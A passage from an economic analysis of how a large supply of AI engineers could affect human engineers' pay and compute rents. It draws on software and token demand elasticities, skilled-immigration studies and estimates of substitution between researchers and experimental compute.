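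The share also changes as engineering gets cheaper. If the price of engineering fell by 90 percent at the second firm, engineering would shrink to about 6 percent of the cost and η would drop to about 0.3. Further price cuts would lower the final price very little, because customers would be paying almost entirely for other things. An elasticity measured on small price changes can therefore badly overstate the response to a tenfold rise in supply. The same could happen across the whole economy once AI does most of its work.

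For human engineers alone, the closest substitute is AI engineers. If people account for half the cost of engineering, σ between people and AI is 3, and demand for engineering has an η of 2, the same formula gives an elasticity of 2.5. A one percent rise in human pay, with the price of AI unchanged, would reduce the hours human engineers are hired for by 2.5 percent, so they would have little power to bargain for higher pay.

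### How much software is left to build

The best argument for a high η is the amount of software nobody has written because it would cost too much. Rutt's *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers* describes a manufacturer with 50 employees, which probably runs its factory floor from spreadsheets and a whiteboard. If development cost a tenth as much, the manufacturer could afford a program that reads its machines' output, tracks waste by shift and fills in its certification paperwork. Hospitals, school districts and farm cooperatives have similar unmet needs. Copying a generic program costs almost nothing, but fitting it to one customer takes engineers, so cheaper engineering would make many small markets worth serving.

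Rutt, who has spent most of his career building software companies, also argues that software creates demand for more software. A company with a customer database soon wants analytics, a mobile version, backups and tools for moving the data elsewhere. By contrast, burning coal in a factory didn't create a need for coal in the accounting office. Some of this effect would appear in the formula as a large D instead of a high η, since each new program makes the next one more valuable.

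The record of the past two decades fits this view. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, finds that American software output per developer, adjusted for price changes, rose 150 percent between 2003 and 2025. Firms still hired more developers because total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year. Productivity growth rose from 3.9 percent a year before 2022 to 6.0 percent afterwards, though Bessen calls the newer figures only suggestive.

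These numbers allow a rough estimate of the elasticity of demand for software. A rise of 150 percent over 22 years is a little over 4 percent a year. If prices fell at that rate and falling prices caused all the growth in output, the elasticity would be about 2.2. But other factors surely contributed, since incomes rose and smartphones appeared in the same years. If demand would have grown by 4 percent a year at constant prices, the elasticity would be about 1.25. With ten times as many engineers, Patel's chip would earn a rent of about $10 at the higher elasticity or $4.50 at the lower, provided that demand for engineering is as elastic as demand for software.

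The argument for a low η starts from the fact that firms do their most valuable projects first. When engineering is expensive, they stop early, and the remaining projects are worth less than those they have already built. Ten times as many engineers would quickly move down to these less valuable projects, and customers can take only so many new features in a year.

Other work can also hold engineering back. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this by comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendars. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but output and employment changed by less than that gain would suggest. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes went back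 for revision.

That result concerns agents whose work people have to check. An AI system that could do everything an engineer does would also review code, so that bottleneck might disappear. Other bottlenecks are further from engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They argue that AI speeds up the building, but that better models won't be enough to automate the other two. Rutt expects demand to grow enormously, but he concedes something similar about his manufacturer, where nobody can say exactly what the program should do or fix it when it breaks. He calls this the weakest link in his argument.

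Even if demand is elastic now, it may not stay that way. Bessen gives the example of cloth. During the 19th century, machines eliminated most of the labour needed to make a yard of it, but the price fell and people bought so much more that textile employment grew for over a century. By the middle of the 20th century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, so lower prices no longer raised sales much and further automation cut jobs. The same happened with steel and cars.

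The demand curve at the start of this section has a single η, so it can't represent this. If η were 2 throughout, a hundredfold increase in supply would leave a rent of $2.85. If η were 2 for the first tenfold increase and 0.5 for the second, engineering would support a rent of only 9 cents. Bessen sees no sign of saturation in software yet, and considers a 50 percent gain in productivity small compared with the gains the industry has already absorbed. A tenfold increase within a few years is a much harder test, and it would leave people far less time to find new uses for software than the century they had with cloth.

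### What sales of AI tokens reveal

Tokens are the easiest part of this market to measure because their prices change often and usage data is public. Demirer and colleagues made the most careful estimate. They used OpenRouter data on open-source models, which several companies often sell at different prices, and checked how daily use changed when one seller became cheaper.

A simple comparison gave an elasticity of 0.55, but better models cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price. Comparing sellers of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Allowing for lasting differences between sellers and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, also described demand as inelastic overall because expensive models kept many users. That study has the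 same problem of separating price from quality.

The elasticity of 1.11 partly reflects customers who switched sellers without buying more tokens overall, so the figure for the whole market must be lower. The Jevons paradox requires an elasticity above 1, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that it is unlikely to hold in the short run. They don't rule it out over longer periods, since firms may take years to decide how to use AI. Part of the measured response to price may also come from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the seller for the customer, partly by price.

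A promotion in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI had released its newest models, Luna, Terra and Sol, on 9 July. OpenRouter sold Luna and Terra at half price from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by about 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra but left Sol's unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Together, the discounts lowered Luna's price by 90 percent and Terra's by 60 percent. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra and 1.1-fold for Sol. After adjusting for Sol's growth, the price elasticity of demand is about 1.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Terra.

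It is hard to say how much of that was new use. Luna and Terra's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points and rival companies' share fell by 5.3, from which OpenRouter concludes that three quarters of the gain came from competitors. But shares always add up to 100 percent, so rivals would have lost share even if every additional token had been new use, and use of their models mostly rose during those weeks.

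Any of these figures could mislead, because demand was growing fast enough to hide the effect of a doubled price. When the promotion ended and the price of both models doubled, their combined use over the next six days averaged 38 percent more than during the promotion.

Monthly totals are even harder to interpret. From October to November 2026, paid token use rose 79 percent while the average price fell 39 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Dividing one percentage by the other suggests an elasticity of 2. The constant-elasticity formula is more accurate for changes this large and gives about 1.2, which is consistent with the 8 percent rise in spending. Neither number is a reliable estimate of elasticity, because most prices didn't fall. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), from the price tracker overfeed.news, found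 that 83 percent of the paid models on OpenRouter kept the same list price all month, and that there were nearly as many increases as cuts.

The average price per token can fall without any price cuts if people use more of the cheap models. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens, half at $10 per million and half at $1, for $550 in total. The next month they buy the same again plus another 79 million of the cheap tokens. Use rises 79 percent, spending rises 14 percent and the average price falls 36 percent. These changes are close to November's, but they don't show how buyers respond to price, because no price in the example changed. EconoTimes reports higher use of two inexpensive models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and a DeepSeek Flash model. Chip rents rose in the same month, so the lower average price did not mean that computing had become cheaper.

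Over a longer period, the same crude arithmetic gives higher numbers. Between early January and mid-November 2026, OpenRouter's paid token use grew 44-fold and the average price fell 83 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). That would be an elasticity of about 2.1, but it counts the year's rush into agents as a response to price. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that among customers of the expense-management company Ramp, token use rose 11.1-fold and spending rose 4.7-fold.

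OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, and in the latest four weeks use rose 39 percent while spending didn't grow. The elasticity is closer to 1 than to zero, although Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, takes these figures to mean that it is approaching zero. At zero, use wouldn't have grown, and spending would have fallen as fast as the price. Kedrosky cautions that OpenRouter is only part of the market but considers its data a useful guide, partly because most of its users are developers and others who want the newest models.

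Even a perfect estimate of the elasticity for tokens would differ from the η in the rent formula, because tokens are an input to engineering. The rule for derived demand therefore applies to them too, with s now AI's share of the cost of engineering. While that share is small, the elasticity for tokens mostly reflects how easily AI replaces people. If σ between AI and people is 2 and η for engineering is only 0.5, the elasticity for tokens will be 1.85 when AI is a tenth of the cost and 0.65 when it is nine tenths. As prices fall, spending on AI could rise for years while agents take over existing work, then shrink with each further price cut once they do most of it.

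## What past inflows of skilled workers did to pay

Token sales show how buyers respond to cheaper AI, but skilled immigration is better evidence on pay because it shows what happened to engineers when many more of them arrived. Dwarkesh Patel relies on this evidence for his view that engineers' pay, and with it the price of renting chips, might not fall. Research on whole economies partly supports him, but the most comparable studies of single occupations find that people already doing the same kind of work as the immigrants ended up worse off.

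### What the lump of labour fallacy is about

A speaker in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, illustrates the fallacy with the British economist David Ricardo, who feared two centuries ago that machines would put people out of work. Machines did take over the jobs of his time, yet the employment rate of Americans of prime working age is now higher than in any period except around 2000. As goods became cheaper, people spent the leftover money on services, which created new jobs.

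Those new jobs were mostly in other occupations, so the example provides little evidence about pay in an occupation that machines or immigrants enter in large numbers.

Pay might hold up for several reasons, including specialisation. If foreign engineers do more of the programming, some local engineers move into management or sales, where knowing the customers and the language matters more. Those who move also become more valuable because they have more programmers to work with.

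Skilled immigrants also invent things. A better database raises output at firms that never employed its designer, so it can raise pay well outside the designer's own occupation.

Firms also invest more when the workforce grows. Wages fall at first because more people share the same buildings and machines, but this makes buildings and machines more profitable, so firms add more of them. Once the stock of buildings and machines has grown by the same proportion as the workforce, wages return to their original level.

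Immigrants also spend what they earn. An engineer who moves to Seattle needs housing, groceries and haircuts, which creates work for the people who provide them.

Investment and spending mainly support wages in general, so they do little to stop engineers' pay from falling relative to everyone else's if all the newcomers are engineers.

### Computer scientists in the internet boom

The best precedent for a sudden supply of software engineers is the arrival of foreign programmers in the United States in the 1990s. Many came on the H-1B visa, which lets American firms employ foreign graduates in specialised jobs for up to six years. Congress capped new visas at 65,000 a year, then raised the cap to 115,000 for 1999 and 195,000 for 2000 to 2003. By 1999, nearly two thirds of the visas went to people in computer-related jobs.

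Between 1990 and 2000, the number of computer scientists, a category that includes software developers, grew by 161 percent, and immigrants' share of the occupation rose from 11 to 19 percent. Median weekly pay in the occupation rose by 18 percent after inflation. The internet had increased demand for computer scientists, so measuring the effect of immigration requires estimating how much more pay would have risen without the immigrants.

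Bound, Khanna and Morales (2018), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States*, used a model of the American economy to estimate the effects of immigration by computer scientists. In the model, firms hire computer scientists, other graduates and people without degrees. Foreign computer scientists fill every place that the visa cap allows and earn the same pay as Americans. Americans choose what to study and can change occupation later, though this gets harder with age. The economists fitted the model to data for 1994 to 2001, then ran it again with the same technological changes but with the number of foreign computer scientists held at its 1994 level. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect.

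In 1994, there were 0.99 American and 0.13 foreign computer scientists for every 100 American workers of all kinds. By 2001, those figures had risen to 1.37 and 0.40, for a total of 1.77. If the foreign figure had stayed at 0.13 and the American figure had still reached 1.37, the total would have been 1.50. The inflow therefore made the occupation about 18 percent larger in 2001 than it would otherwise have been.

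The effect on pay depends on the elasticity of demand for computer scientists. In this model, this elasticity is how much the ratio of computer scientists to other graduates changes when their relative pay changes. Bound, Khanna and Morales ran the model with elasticities of 1.02, 1.99 and 3.98. An earlier study of engineers by Ryoo and Rosen found values between 1.2 and 2.2.

| Effect of immigration in 2001 | Elasticity about 1 | Elasticity about 2 | Elasticity about 4 |
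|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of computer scientists | −5.1% | −3.5% | −2.6% |
| Americans working as computer scientists | −10.8% | −9.3% | −6.1% |
| All computer scientists | +6.4% | +8.0% | +11.5% |
| Pay of other graduates | +0.3% | +0.1% | +0.04% |
| Pay of people without degrees | +0.4% | +0.4% | +0.5% |
| Income of all US workers | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.3% |

American workers as a group gained $8.2 billion to $10.9 billion in 2001, in 1999 dollars. Information technology output was 1.9 to 2.5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and its prices were about 2 percent lower. The Americans who remained computer scientists lost $2.6 billion to $6 billion.

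Their losses would have been larger if other Americans hadn't left the field or avoided it. For every 100 foreign computer scientists who came, 33 to 61 Americans ended up in other graduate jobs. When Bound and colleagues changed the model so that nobody could switch occupations or degrees, the fall in pay at an elasticity of 2 grew from 3.5 to 7.5 percent.

The model includes innovation, which Patel gives as a main reason for wages to hold up. In the model, a 1 percent increase in the number of computer scientists in the technology sector makes every firm in the sector 0.23 percent more productive. That figure is probably too high, because it attributes all of the sector's technical progress to computer scientists. Even so, innovation helps the computer scientists themselves very little.

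| Strength of the innovation effect | Income of all US workers | Pay of computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.03% | −3.6% |
| As estimated (0.23) | +0.21% | −3.5% |
| About twice the estimate (0.5) | +0.41% | −3.3% |

Nearly all of the gain to workers as a whole comes from innovation, which helps them mostly by making technology cheaper. In the main version of the model, people spend a fixed share of their income on technology, so a more productive industry sells more but takes in no more money from them. In a version where buyers respond much more strongly to lower prices, the gain to workers as a whole doubled, but computer scientists' pay still fell by 3.4 percent.

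The model takes the internet boom as given, so it leaves out one way immigrants might have helped computer scientists. If foreign engineers founded companies or created products that made firms want more engineers, they caused some of the growth in demand, and the true loss was smaller than the model's estimate.

In *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, Bound, Braga and colleagues (2015) used an earlier model that covered only the market for computer scientists but included the slump after the boom. Using elasticities between 1.3 and 4.0, they estimated that without the growth in foreign recruitment since 1994, computer scientists' pay would have been 2.8 to 3.8 percent higher in 2004, 7.0 to 13.6 percent more Americans would have worked in the field, and enrolment in computer science degrees would have been 20 to 26 percent higher. The two models share much of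 their design, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be.

Neither model measures the elasticity from an actual change in the supply of engineers. Firms sponsor H-1B workers, so more come when demand is strong, which makes it hard to separate the workers' effect on pay from the effect of demand.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1992

The collapse of the Soviet Union came closer to an experiment, because events in American mathematics did not cause it. Soviet authorities had restricted contact with the West for decades, and mathematics had developed differently on the two sides. For every American paper on integral equations there were 1.4 Soviet ones, but in statistics there were only 0.06. When emigration became possible, some American mathematicians gained many new colleagues in their specialities, while others gained almost none.

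Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared the publication records of 29,392 American mathematicians with those of 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States. The newcomers were only about 1 percent of the profession, but between 1992 and 2008 each published on average about 20 more papers than the average American, who published 6.8. They came to write about 12 percent of the papers published in the United States in the ten fields that Soviet mathematicians had most favoured, compared with less than 4 percent in the ten most American fields.

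Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work matched the Soviet mix of fields, then tracked that person's output before and after 1992. An American whose work matched perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work didn't match at all. Over 17 years, that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. Few people were at either extreme. Even among the most productive Americans, the match ranged from zero to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A mathematician at 0.3 would have lost about a tenth of the average output.

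The Americans most exposed to the newcomers had been publishing slightly more each year before 1990, but their output dropped sharply afterwards. They also became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a major paper. The losses were, if anything, larger ten to fifteen years after the Soviets arrived.

Some Americans learned a great deal from the Soviet mathematicians. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had asked everyone in the country who might help with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and a Soviet visitor knew how to approach it. American papers also began to cite Soviet work about three times as often. But Borjas and Doran found no sign that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the ones Americans no longer wrote.

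The probable reason is that universities had a limited number of posts. In the 1991–92 hiring season, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty jobs in mathematics, and unemployment among new American PhDs in the subject reached 12 percent. Readers' attention was also limited, so a good paper that would once have found readers might now go unread. The study measures papers, not salaries, but it shows that even outstanding newcomers with new ideas can harm people who do similar work when the number of posts doesn't grow.

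### Studies that find gains

Other economists have compared American cities. Peri, Shih and Sparber (2014) found that skilled immigrants raised both the employment and the pay of American graduates. Kerr and Lincoln (2010) found that more H-1B workers led to more patents, with no apparent loss of jobs for Americans and little effect on their pay. According to Bound and colleagues, both teams tried to separate the effect of immigrants from the effect of local growth. They used the national number of H-1B workers and assumed that when it rose, cities that already depended on such workers would receive more of them. If those cities then did better than others, immigration was a likely cause.

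The weakness of this method is that the cities with the most H-1B workers were often technology centres such as Silicon Valley, where the internet boom would have raised pay anyway.

Visa lotteries avoid that problem, because chance decides which firms get a worker. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2015) compared firms that won the H-1B lotteries for 2006 and 2007 with firms that lost. As Bound and colleagues report, the winners did not employ more people or file more patents than the losers, probably because the losers had hired someone equally good instead. This suggests that foreign and American engineers are close substitutes within a firm, but it can't show what happens to pay when every firm has more engineers to choose from. Peri, Shih and Sparber also tried to use the 2007 and 2008 lotteries, but found too little random variation between cities to reach a reliable answer.

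The wider literature is also divided. *Are College Graduate Immigrants on Work Visas Cheaper than Natives* (2021) cites nine studies in which foreign workers displaced local ones in at least some occupations, and others in which the two groups made each other more productive.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studies measuring the pay of different groups. In the model of the 1990s, with an elasticity of 2, the same immigrants lowered computer scientists' pay by 3.5 percent and raised the pay of people without degrees by 0.4 percent. Computer scientists were less than 6 percent of American graduates in 2000, so a study of all graduates in a city mostly measures people who didn't compete with the immigrants.

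Rising demand for workers can also hide a loss from immigration. Recruiting abroad is costly, so firms may do it mainly when they are expanding. Bound and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that immigrants would then replace no one and lower no one's pay, but pay and employment would grow more slowly than without them. Cities that recruited many foreigners would also have hired many Americans, so a simple comparison of cities would make immigration look helpful.

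How an inflow affects pay also depends on whether employers can add jobs. A software company that sells more can hire more engineers, while a mathematics department usually has to wait for someone to retire. That is a reason to expect engineers to lose less than the mathematicians did. Software companies face limits too, though, such as the time people have to review code.

Measuring pay over a longer period allows time for firms to invest and find new uses for engineers, but it also allows time for Americans to choose other careers, which can make the results misleading. If pay recovers because fewer students take computer science, those who remain do benefit, but the recovery doesn't mean that demand has caught up with supply. Researchers can therefore find no long-run effect on wages in an occupation that many local workers have left.

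### How far AI engineers resemble immigrants

The rent on a chip running an AI engineer corresponds to the immigrants' own pay. In the model of the 1990s, foreign computer scientists earned the same as American ones, so they too earned 2.6 to 5.1 percent less than they would have if fewer had come. Managers, customers and other workers benefited from the immigrants' work, but the chip's owner would not receive gains of that kind.

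The inflow of the 1990s was also small. It added 18 percent to the occupation, while Patel's ten million AI engineers would add 48 percent. The next table extends the model's elasticities to an inflow ten times that of the 1990s, which would make the occupation 2.8 times as large. The last two columns use the simple demand curve from earlier and assume that no Americans leave the occupation.

| Elasticity | Actual inflow, Americans can leave | Actual inflow, nobody leaves | Ten times the inflow, nobody leaves |
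|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | −5% | −15% | −64% |
| 1.99 | −3% | −8% | −40% |
| 3.98 | −3% | −4% | −23% |

For the actual inflow, the demand curve gives a result close to the full model's, which is a 7.5 percent loss in pay at an elasticity of 2 when nobody can leave. The last column is much less certain, because Bound and colleagues calculated their demand curve for between 4 and 7 computer scientists per 100 other graduates. The actual number rose from about 4.6 to 6.0, and ten times the inflow would take it to about 14. Nobody has observed what firms would do with that many. They might run out of valuable projects, in which case pay would fall further than the table shows, or they might find new uses for software that keep pay higher. Bound, Khanna and Morales suspected that nearly unlimited skilled immigration would have dramatic effects, not all of them good.

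Workers leaving the occupation would also protect pay much less than in the 1990s, when Americans who moved to other occupations offset between a third and three fifths of the inflow. If the inflow were ten times as large, every American computer scientist could leave and there would still be about 70 percent more computer scientists than with no immigration.

The supply of AI engineers could also grow much faster than past inflows of skilled workers did. The number of computer scientists grew by about 10 percent a year in the 1990s while their pay rose. If the elasticity of demand was between 1 and 4, the number that firms wanted at unchanged pay must have grown by 12 to 18 percent a year. Patel says that the compute of leading AI companies triples each year. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports an estimate that the AI workforce of OpenAI and Anthropic could grow tenfold a year once more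 efficient software is included. Tripling AI's work adds only 2 percent to all engineering when AI does 1 percent of it, but 60 percent when AI does 30 percent. The larger increase is several times the yearly growth in demand during the internet boom.

AI companies can grow this fast because they can copy a trained engineer. Patel notes that each human engineer has to learn the job separately, whereas an AI company pays once to train a model and spreads the cost over all its users. Every copy can also be as good as the best one. This could matter a lot, since the Soviet mathematicians added only 1 percent more people but had a large effect when they were among the best in their fields.

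The benefit from new ideas is less certain when the new workers are copies of an AI model. Diaconis gained because a Soviet mathematician knew something that no one he could find in America knew. The millionth copy of a model starts with the same knowledge as the first. More copies can still do more research, but they don't bring a separate scientific tradition.

There is also less to stop the price of AI engineers from falling. Employers must pay H-1B workers at least the prevailing wage for the job, though critics say firms get around the rule by advertising a junior position and hiring someone overqualified. Even without the rule, few engineers would move abroad for less than they could earn at home. An AI engineer's price can fall until the chip running it could be used more profitably for something else.

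Unlike immigrants, AI engineers don't spend money, but this matters less for engineers' pay than it might seem. Households in the model of the 1990s spend about 5 percent of their income on information technology, so an immigrant engineer earning $160,000 would spend only about $8,000 a year on it, far too little to pay for another engineer. Immigrants' spending mostly supports other occupations, and losing it would matter more if AI replaced people throughout the economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the standard argument that if machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do. Demand for human work would then depend heavily on what those owners chose to buy.

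Whether investment could keep pace depends on how many kinds of work AI can do. In 1994, about 1.1 of every 100 American workers were computer scientists, so a tenfold increase would have meant adding roughly 10 workers per 100. If all the added workers became computer scientists, computer scientists' pay would fall by 69 percent at an elasticity of 2. The workforce would be only 10 percent larger if they spread evenly across all occupations. In the simple model of output used earlier, wages would then fall by about 3 percent at first and recover once buildings and machines had also grown by 10 percent. That would take a little over three years if buildings and machines grew by 3 percent a year.

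This is the most favourable case for Patel's view that labour, and therefore compute, will keep its value, because a chip can do a different job as soon as its owner loads different software. But the case requires AI that can do most jobs, not just engineering. American computer scientists who faced foreign competition in the 1990s could move into other graduate work, where the immigrants had made them slightly more valuable. If AI can do that work too, chips may keep earning high rents while human engineers have fewer other jobs to move into.

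## Engineers and experimental compute in AI research

AI engineers could raise the value of whatever they work with, just as foreign programmers made some other graduates more valuable in the 1990s. In AI research, much of what they work with is computing power. Most ideas for training a better model have to be tested in experiments, which can require large numbers of chips. A company that uses AI engineers in this research needs some chips to run the engineers and others to run the experiments they design.

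Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training runs of its models took the other 10 percent. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI engineers, but the amount is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 percent or less.

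AI engineers share the chips available for experiments, so each additional engineer adds less, and the chip that runs it becomes less valuable. But the chips that run experiments become more valuable, because more people and agents have something worth testing. The usual objection to Dwarkesh Patel's $250,000 chip accounts for only the fall in value of the chips that run engineers.

### Ten times as many engineers

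A constant-elasticity production function shows how large the two effects are:

Y = (½ L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½ E<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Y is research output, such as the speed at which a company improves its algorithms. L is engineering labour, human or artificial, and E is experimental compute. The two coefficients of ½ give these inputs equal weight. σ measures how easily engineers can replace experimental compute, for instance by designing better experiments so that fewer are needed. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of L and E.

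The marginal product of an engineer is ½ (Y/L)<sup>1/σ</sup>, and that of experimental compute is ½ (Y/E)<sup>1/σ</sup>. With one unit of each input, Y is 1 and both marginal products are 0.5. If σ is 0.5 and labour rises to ten units while experimental compute stays at one, Y rises to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.82. An engineer's marginal product falls to (1.82/10)<sup>2</sup>, or about 3 percent, of its old level, and that of experimental compute rises by a factor of 1.82<sup>2</sup>, or about 3.3.

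| σ | Research output | One more engineer adds | One more unit of experimental compute adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much | 3% of what it did | 3.3 times what it did |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times as much | 66% | 2.1 times |

At every σ in the table, the value of engineers falls and the value of experimental compute rises, but the engineers' loss varies far more than compute's gain. When σ is low, nine new engineers with no extra chips mostly wait for the same experiments to finish.

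These figures are in units of research, not money. If a company's next model improvement earns less than the last one, engineers and experimental compute both become less valuable. In the example where σ is 0.5, a unit of research would have to lose about 70 percent of its value before experimental compute was worth less than at the start.

### Moving chips between the two uses

If a chip adds more in experiments than it does running AI engineers, the company will move chips to experiments until a chip adds the same amount in either use.

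Suppose one of the ten units of labour is human, AI supplies the other nine, and one unit of compute can run ten units of AI engineers. The company then has 1.9 units of compute, 0.9 for engineers and 1 for experiments. The next table compares the value of a chip with what it added in experiments before the AI engineers arrived.

| σ | Chip running engineers, before any move | Chip running experiments, before any move | Any chip, after the move | Share of chips running engineers, after the move | Human engineer, after the move |
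|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 times | 3.3 times | 2.3 times | 20% | 23% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 47% | 32% |
| 2 | 6.6 times | 2.1 times | 5.5 times | 90% | 55% |

With σ at 0.5, the company has more AI engineers than it can use, so it shuts many of them down and runs more experiments. With σ at 2, it runs more AI engineers and cuts experiments to a tenth of its compute. In both cases, the value of a chip more than doubles, even though the company has nearly twice as many chips, and a human engineer becomes worth much less.

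More efficient AI engineers would widen that gap. If one unit of compute could run twenty of them instead of ten, a chip would be worth 2.7 times its original value with σ at 0.5 and 10.5 times with σ at 2. A human engineer's pay would fall to 13 percent and 53 percent of its original level, respectively. In the market for ordinary engineering, greater efficiency raised the rent on compute only when the elasticity of demand was above 1. Here, it raises the rent only if research doesn't lose value too quickly as companies do more of it.

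This makes AI research one of the better reasons to expect high rents, since AI companies could outbid other users for chips. The level of rents depends on σ, and there has been only one serious attempt to measure σ.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody can observe σ directly, so they inferred it from how the companies responded to prices. A company that keeps its costs down will choose its inputs so that

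ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of human researchers, w is their pay and r is the rent of compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over these years. If companies responded by greatly increasing the compute per researcher, σ must be high.

The estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between engineers and compute was 2.58, which suggests that they are close substitutes. At that value, if the price of compute halves relative to pay, a company uses about six times as much compute per engineer. If σ were 0.5, it would use only 41 percent more.

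But a given amount of compute may be less useful to researchers than it used to be. An experiment that was large in 2016 may reveal little about a model that takes thousands of times as much compute to train. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the formula, in which the input is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. That number depends on research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

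The same facts can support both results. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to pay and a company uses six times as much per researcher, while its largest training run grows tenfold. Each near-frontier experiment then takes ten times the compute at half the price, so it costs five times as much relative to pay, and each researcher gets 40 percent fewer experiments. A fivefold price rise that reduces use by only 40 percent implies a σ of about 0.3.

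| Data and method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all their checks. This overstates the consistency of the raw-compute version, where the estimates changed from showing the inputs as substitutes to showing them as complements when compute prices were calculated differently.

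They don't settle on either version. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

The near-frontier version has a more basic problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Otherwise, the regression mostly has to explain how many people the companies employed.

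The one-third ratio of experimental to training compute is doubtful. If Epoch AI is right that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments, then experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two sources probably distinguish research from training differently. An error of the same size every year wouldn't affect either estimate, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both.

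The other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. The compute rents are cloud prices for the chips each company was probably using. The study also treats all researchers as equally good, so it can't show the effect of having smarter or faster ones.

The two estimates of σ imply similar values for a chip if the company cannot move its chips. With ten times the labour, experimental compute becomes about 1.8 times as valuable if σ is 2.58, and about twice as valuable if σ is close to zero. The results differ much more if the company can move its chips. If σ is 2.58, a chip is then worth 6.6 times its original value and a human engineer keeps 66 percent of theirs. If σ is close to zero, a chip is worth 1.8 times its original value and an engineer keeps 18 percent.

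### How to get a better answer

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on σ inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and the question of whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow, on which the two estimates differ. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson calls a closely related question a key crux: whether the most important improvements to algorithms carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, engineers can learn a great deal from experiments that use little compute.

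The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but admit it would be expensive. Using AI agents instead of extra people would make it cheaper. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, earlier proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and checking directly how well improvements found in small training runs work in large ones.

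The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret. In the equal-weights example, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2. Few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With ten times the researchers, output would be 1.8 times as high if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times as high if σ is 2, a difference a company would notice. Until recently, no company could have given a team ten times its usual labour for a few months, but a company could now do so with AI agents.

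### Whether AI companies are already short of compute

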